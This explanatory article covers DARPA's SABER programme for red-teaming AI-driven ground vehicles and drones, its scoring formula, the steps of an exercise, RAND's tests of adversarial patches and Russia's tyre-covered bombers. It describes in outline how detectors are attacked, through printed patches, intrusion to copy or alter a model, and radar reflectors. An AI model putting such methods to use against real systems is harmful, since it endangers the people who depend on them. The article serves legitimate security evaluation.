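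DARPA is trying to build a red team for military vehicles and drones that rely on AI. It announced the programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*).

### The gap between laboratory and battlefield

DARPA's *SABER* programme page says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to military systems therefore remain largely unknown. The claim is about military operations. Outside that setting, Wang and colleagues had already tried published attacks on commercially available cars, and most failed.

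In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA justifies the programme by noting that researchers often assume an attacker has the model's parameters and can edit its input directly. In the field, the attacker may be able to do neither, and conditions keep changing. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on the damage attacks can do, and says it is unknown whether real attacks come close. The bound holds only for attacks that have been tried, since a better attack could do more damage than any published one.

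Researchers also tend to study one kind of attack at a time, while SABER combines physical objects, calculated attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which uses directed energy to disrupt sensors. For example, a team might break into a drone's computer and copy its detector, then use the copy to design a patch with a white-box attack instead of a transfer attack.

Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, presented to potential bidders the hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques and tools of all four kinds can assess a military system more effectively than a team without them (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

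### Two exercises in 24 months

The plan has four stages:

| Months | Stage | Expected sensors on the target | Red team's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | – | – |
| 5–13 | Exercise with an autonomous ground vehicle | optical and thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR, radar | reduce its average speed on the way to a destination |
| 14–22 | Exercise with an autonomous rotary-wing drone | optical camera, probably a thermal one | make it fail more of its missions |
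| 23–24 | Final documents and meeting | – | – |

Each exercise includes four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. In the other three, it adds tools that contractors have developed or integrated for the programme. A government team carries out the attacks with the contractors' support, and the developers of the vehicle or drone provide access to it.

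This design only partly tests the hypothesis. The red team attacks the same kind of system four times, so it would probably do better by the ninth month even with its old tools, because it would know the target better. A second team that kept the old tools would separate the two effects, but the public plan does not include one.

The number of sensors makes the red team's task harder than most published tests. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asks whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, and DARPA answers that the red team will need to consider several.

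### How DARPA scores the red team

Benchmarks usually report how far a detector's accuracy falls. SABER's main score also counts what the attack costs and how long it takes:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ sum to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises.

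If the ground vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, the denominator is 0.5 and the score is 2. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

In this example, a 40% rise means a score of 2.8, which the team could reach by slowing the vehicle to about 3 km/h, or by halving the time and the cost while the vehicle still averaged 12 km/h. A higher score could therefore mean that attacks have become quicker and cheaper but no more harmful, so readers of any future results will need to see the three parts of the score separately.

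Bastian's slides describe the inverse of the score as a stand-in for operational security risk. The inverse falls as attacks become more damaging, so a lower value would mean greater risk.

### No public results so far

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the public contracts date from 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems. The contract record, HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids and a term from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. Also in February, Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field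 tests.

If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August, November and February. Outsiders can learn from the programme's design, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never release much, because participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

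### The steps of a red-team exercise

SABER's public documents cover most of what a team testing a vision system has to do, although they do not set out a numbered procedure. NIST's definition and published experiments cover much of the rest.

The team first agrees on the scope and gets permission, which NIST's definition requires. SABER's rules are precise about scope. The team may break into the vehicle's computer and alter the detector's parameters so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would bypass the AI. Outsiders who test a commercial product also need a plan for reporting their findings to its maker, as Wang and colleagues did with the cars.

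Next, the team writes down what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. In SABER, the attacker aims to slow the vehicle or make its mission fail. The call for proposals rules out handing over passwords or model parameters before an attack. According to the later FAQ, DARPA will provide different amounts of information to compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. The FAQ does not define "hidden-box", which presumably means that the attacker cannot even query the model.

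Comparing attackers with different levels of access to a model helps an operator decide which details to keep secret. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, made a small comparison of this kind in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, using an image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with the model itself cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who guessed the design wrongly and had to collect separate training images still cut it to 18%, so keeping the model secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. But the test used a simple classifier and faint digital perturbations, and patches designed for one detector have often lost much more of their effect on another.

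The third step is to map the path from the camera to the action. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere:

- the surroundings in which the system collects its training data
- the sensors
- the link from the sensors to the data store
- the stored training data
- the model itself
- the live feed into the model
- queries that extract the model or its training data
- patches or hidden triggers placed in front of the finished system

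A team can check its own map against MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems.

Testers also have to trace how the rest of the system uses the detector's output. On SABER's ground vehicle, the AI labels the terrain and builds a map of the surroundings. Planning software uses that map to judge where the vehicle can drive, and the controls follow the plan. A pattern that made grass look like rock might therefore slow the vehicle down without hiding anything from it.

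The team can then try its attacks digitally on a surrogate. DARPA says that the government may supply one but that contractors should be prepared to use their own. Digital tests need few resources and quickly eliminate weak ideas, since a patch that fails when pasted perfectly into an image is unlikely to work on a wall.

A simulated test comes next, because it can add movement, distance and changing light. SABER values experience in carrying an attack from simulation into reality, but its documents do not prescribe a simulated stage. *White paper* (2026), a paper on bringing civilian research into defence, recommends search-based testing, in which a program automatically searches for conditions that make a system fail. Engineers have used this method to study braking distances, and the paper proposes applying it to a drone's navigation or target identification. For a patch, such a search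 could show which angles and distances are worth the expense of an outdoor test.

After that, the team prints the patch and takes it outside. DARPA lists viewing angle, lighting, weather and glare among the difficulties, and gives a glare-resistant printing material with accurate colours as an example of a useful tool. Scoring in SABER requires runs without any attack for comparison. The programme's public documents do not mention runs with a plain patch, so that control has to come from the research literature. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), for instance, patches of random noise hid aircraft in digital images much less well than crafted patches of similar size.

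The plain patch matters even more when testers measure speed, because a vehicle may slow down for any unfamiliar object. Suppose it averages 20 km/h on an empty course, 15 km/h past a plain patch and 12 km/h past a patch with the crafted pattern. Under SABER's formula, the attack's effect would be the full 8 km/h loss, although the pattern caused only 3 km/h of it.

The team judges an attack by its effect on the vehicle's task. If an attack makes the camera's detector miss half of the rocks in the vehicle's path but the LiDAR finds them all, the attack has failed, even though it lowered the detector's recall. The system also includes the person supervising the machine, and DARPA says the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on whether it degrades that person's decisions.

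Finally, the team reports what it found, the developers fix it and the team tests again. SABER covers only the report. DARPA says that the red team will share feedback with the developers, but that making their systems more robust is outside the programme. Fixing and retesting follow from the aim in NIST's definition, which is to improve security. The second test needs an adaptive attack, not just the same adversarial patch.

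### Tools and guidance

According to Bastian's slides, no adequate tools exist for red-teaming military AI in operations. Two open tools serve as examples of this gap. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences, and Microsoft's Counterfit automates attacks on a model. Both are useful for the digital step, where they measure how a model's output changes under attack. To measure whether a vehicle slows down, a red team has to connect them to a simulator or to the vehicle's own software.

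One SABER contractor will combine the other contractors' methods into a single toolkit. The slides also describe a more ambitious goal, an AI agent that would receive information about a system and recommend which attacks to try. An earlier DARPA programme, GARD, developed ways to evaluate attacks on vision systems.

Industry seems to concentrate on generative AI and large language models instead of the "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. This is Bastian's informed opinion, reported in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He gives no figures, and he runs a programme meant to fill that gap.

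Testing a vision system involves much work that testing a chatbot does not, such as printing the attack and checking that it still works in the rain. Conversely, DARPA excludes language models and other large generative models from SABER's targets, so the exercises will not show what happens when a vehicle uses a vision-language model that follows instructions written on a sign.

### RAND's case that the threat is smaller than it looks

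Zhang and colleagues at RAND had already asked whether such attacks would be practical in a war. They imagined one side searching for a valuable object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals while the other tried to hide it. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

The researchers' main evidence comes from drone footage of a Jeep. They trained three detectors on different collections of overhead images and designed patches with full knowledge of each detector. In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. They then printed patches, attached them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it from altitudes of up to 400 feet.

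The printed patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Even where they worked, they did not always hide the Jeep. In the examples from 100 feet, two of the detectors reported it as two objects, so an operator would still know that something was there.

The experiment was also hard for the detectors. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues describe how the effect changed with altitude but do not give detection rates for the printed patches, so the result is less precise than the 100-foot figure suggests.

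They estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch at least as large as a football field. Through the same lens, a patch 1 metre wide at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same size from 25,000 feet. But a surveillance aircraft can carry a longer lens, and if that lens makes the vehicle large enough to identify, it enlarges the patch by the same amount, so the patch might work again. The number of pixels across the vehicle is therefore a better guide than altitude to whether a patch will work.

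The argument about video applies whatever lens is used. Even if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector would find it about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, and software could join those detections into a track. The defender can also run several detectors suited to different image sizes, since a patch is unlikely to fool all of them.

A detector may also find the patch itself. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses on drone images. The patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were supposed to hide, which led him to ask whether they count as camouflage.

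Detectors that use radar images were also hard to fool for long. The RAND team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots in a radar image, on top of military vehicles. The reflectors cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, but it scored 56 after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. A cluster of bright spots would also draw attention to the place the attacker wanted to hide.

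RAND's strongest argument is that attackers often have better options than deceiving the detector. Someone who has broken into a military network to alter a detector's input can probably do something more destructive there, although a subtle change might go unnoticed for longer. Someone who wants to hide a vehicle often has cheaper and more reliable methods than a calculated pattern. SABER will not settle whether RAND is right, because its rules exclude attacks that bypass the AI. Its scores can show that attacking the detector became cheaper, but not that it was cheaper than jamming the vehicle's controls.

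RAND's findings also apply better to SABER's drone exercise than to its ground vehicle exercise. A reconnaissance drone may look down from well above 100 feet, while a ground vehicle drives right up to the objects it has to recognise, so a patch beside its route can fill much of the image. The RAND team studied only attacks that hide things and left decoys for later work. Decoys waste the defender's time with false detections.

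### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known wartime example used car tyres, which required no calculation. Satellite images from autumn 2023 showed them spread over bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft with tyres on them.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres at a public event hosted by the think tank CSIS on 13 September 2024 (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Moore as saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

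Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a problem with computer vision, but did not name a model, a missile or a success rate. His remark is narrower than the headline, which presents it as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles. The War Zone also argues that the tyres appeared as Ukraine was acquiring missiles with infrared cameras that compare the target with a stored image. This is plausible, since tyres could change how an aircraft looks to such a camera. But a missile that matches stored images may work quite differently from a neural network trained on satellite photographs, so evidence about one does not apply to the other.

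The evidence on the other side is just as thin. Preligens (2023), which sells software for analysing satellite images, announced that its AI had detected the Tu-95s at Engels "without difficulty" despite their "new coatings." It published no figures and did not mention tyres. RBC-Ukraine's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft* cites the military news site Defense Express, which argues that a network can learn to recognise covered aircraft and points to strikes on Tu-22M3 bombers at the Olenya air base. These strikes do not show that software recognised the aircraft, because a person or coordinates may have guided the drones.

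A proper test could be fairly simple: photograph the same aircraft bare, under tyres and under a plain cover of the same area, from the same angles and in the same light, then run several named detectors on the pictures. The infrared part would be repeated with a missile's matching software. Nobody has published such a test, so it is unknown whether the tyres hide a bomber from most detectors, a few or none.

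Moore was more concerned with how quickly the defender can respond. If retraining a detector to recognise tyres takes six months, the other side can switch to a different covering the next day. RAND is more optimistic, estimating that a countermeasure would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install as a software update. Both estimates start when the defender notices the problem. RAND says how soon that happens depends on luck and on how often someone checks the detector's results.
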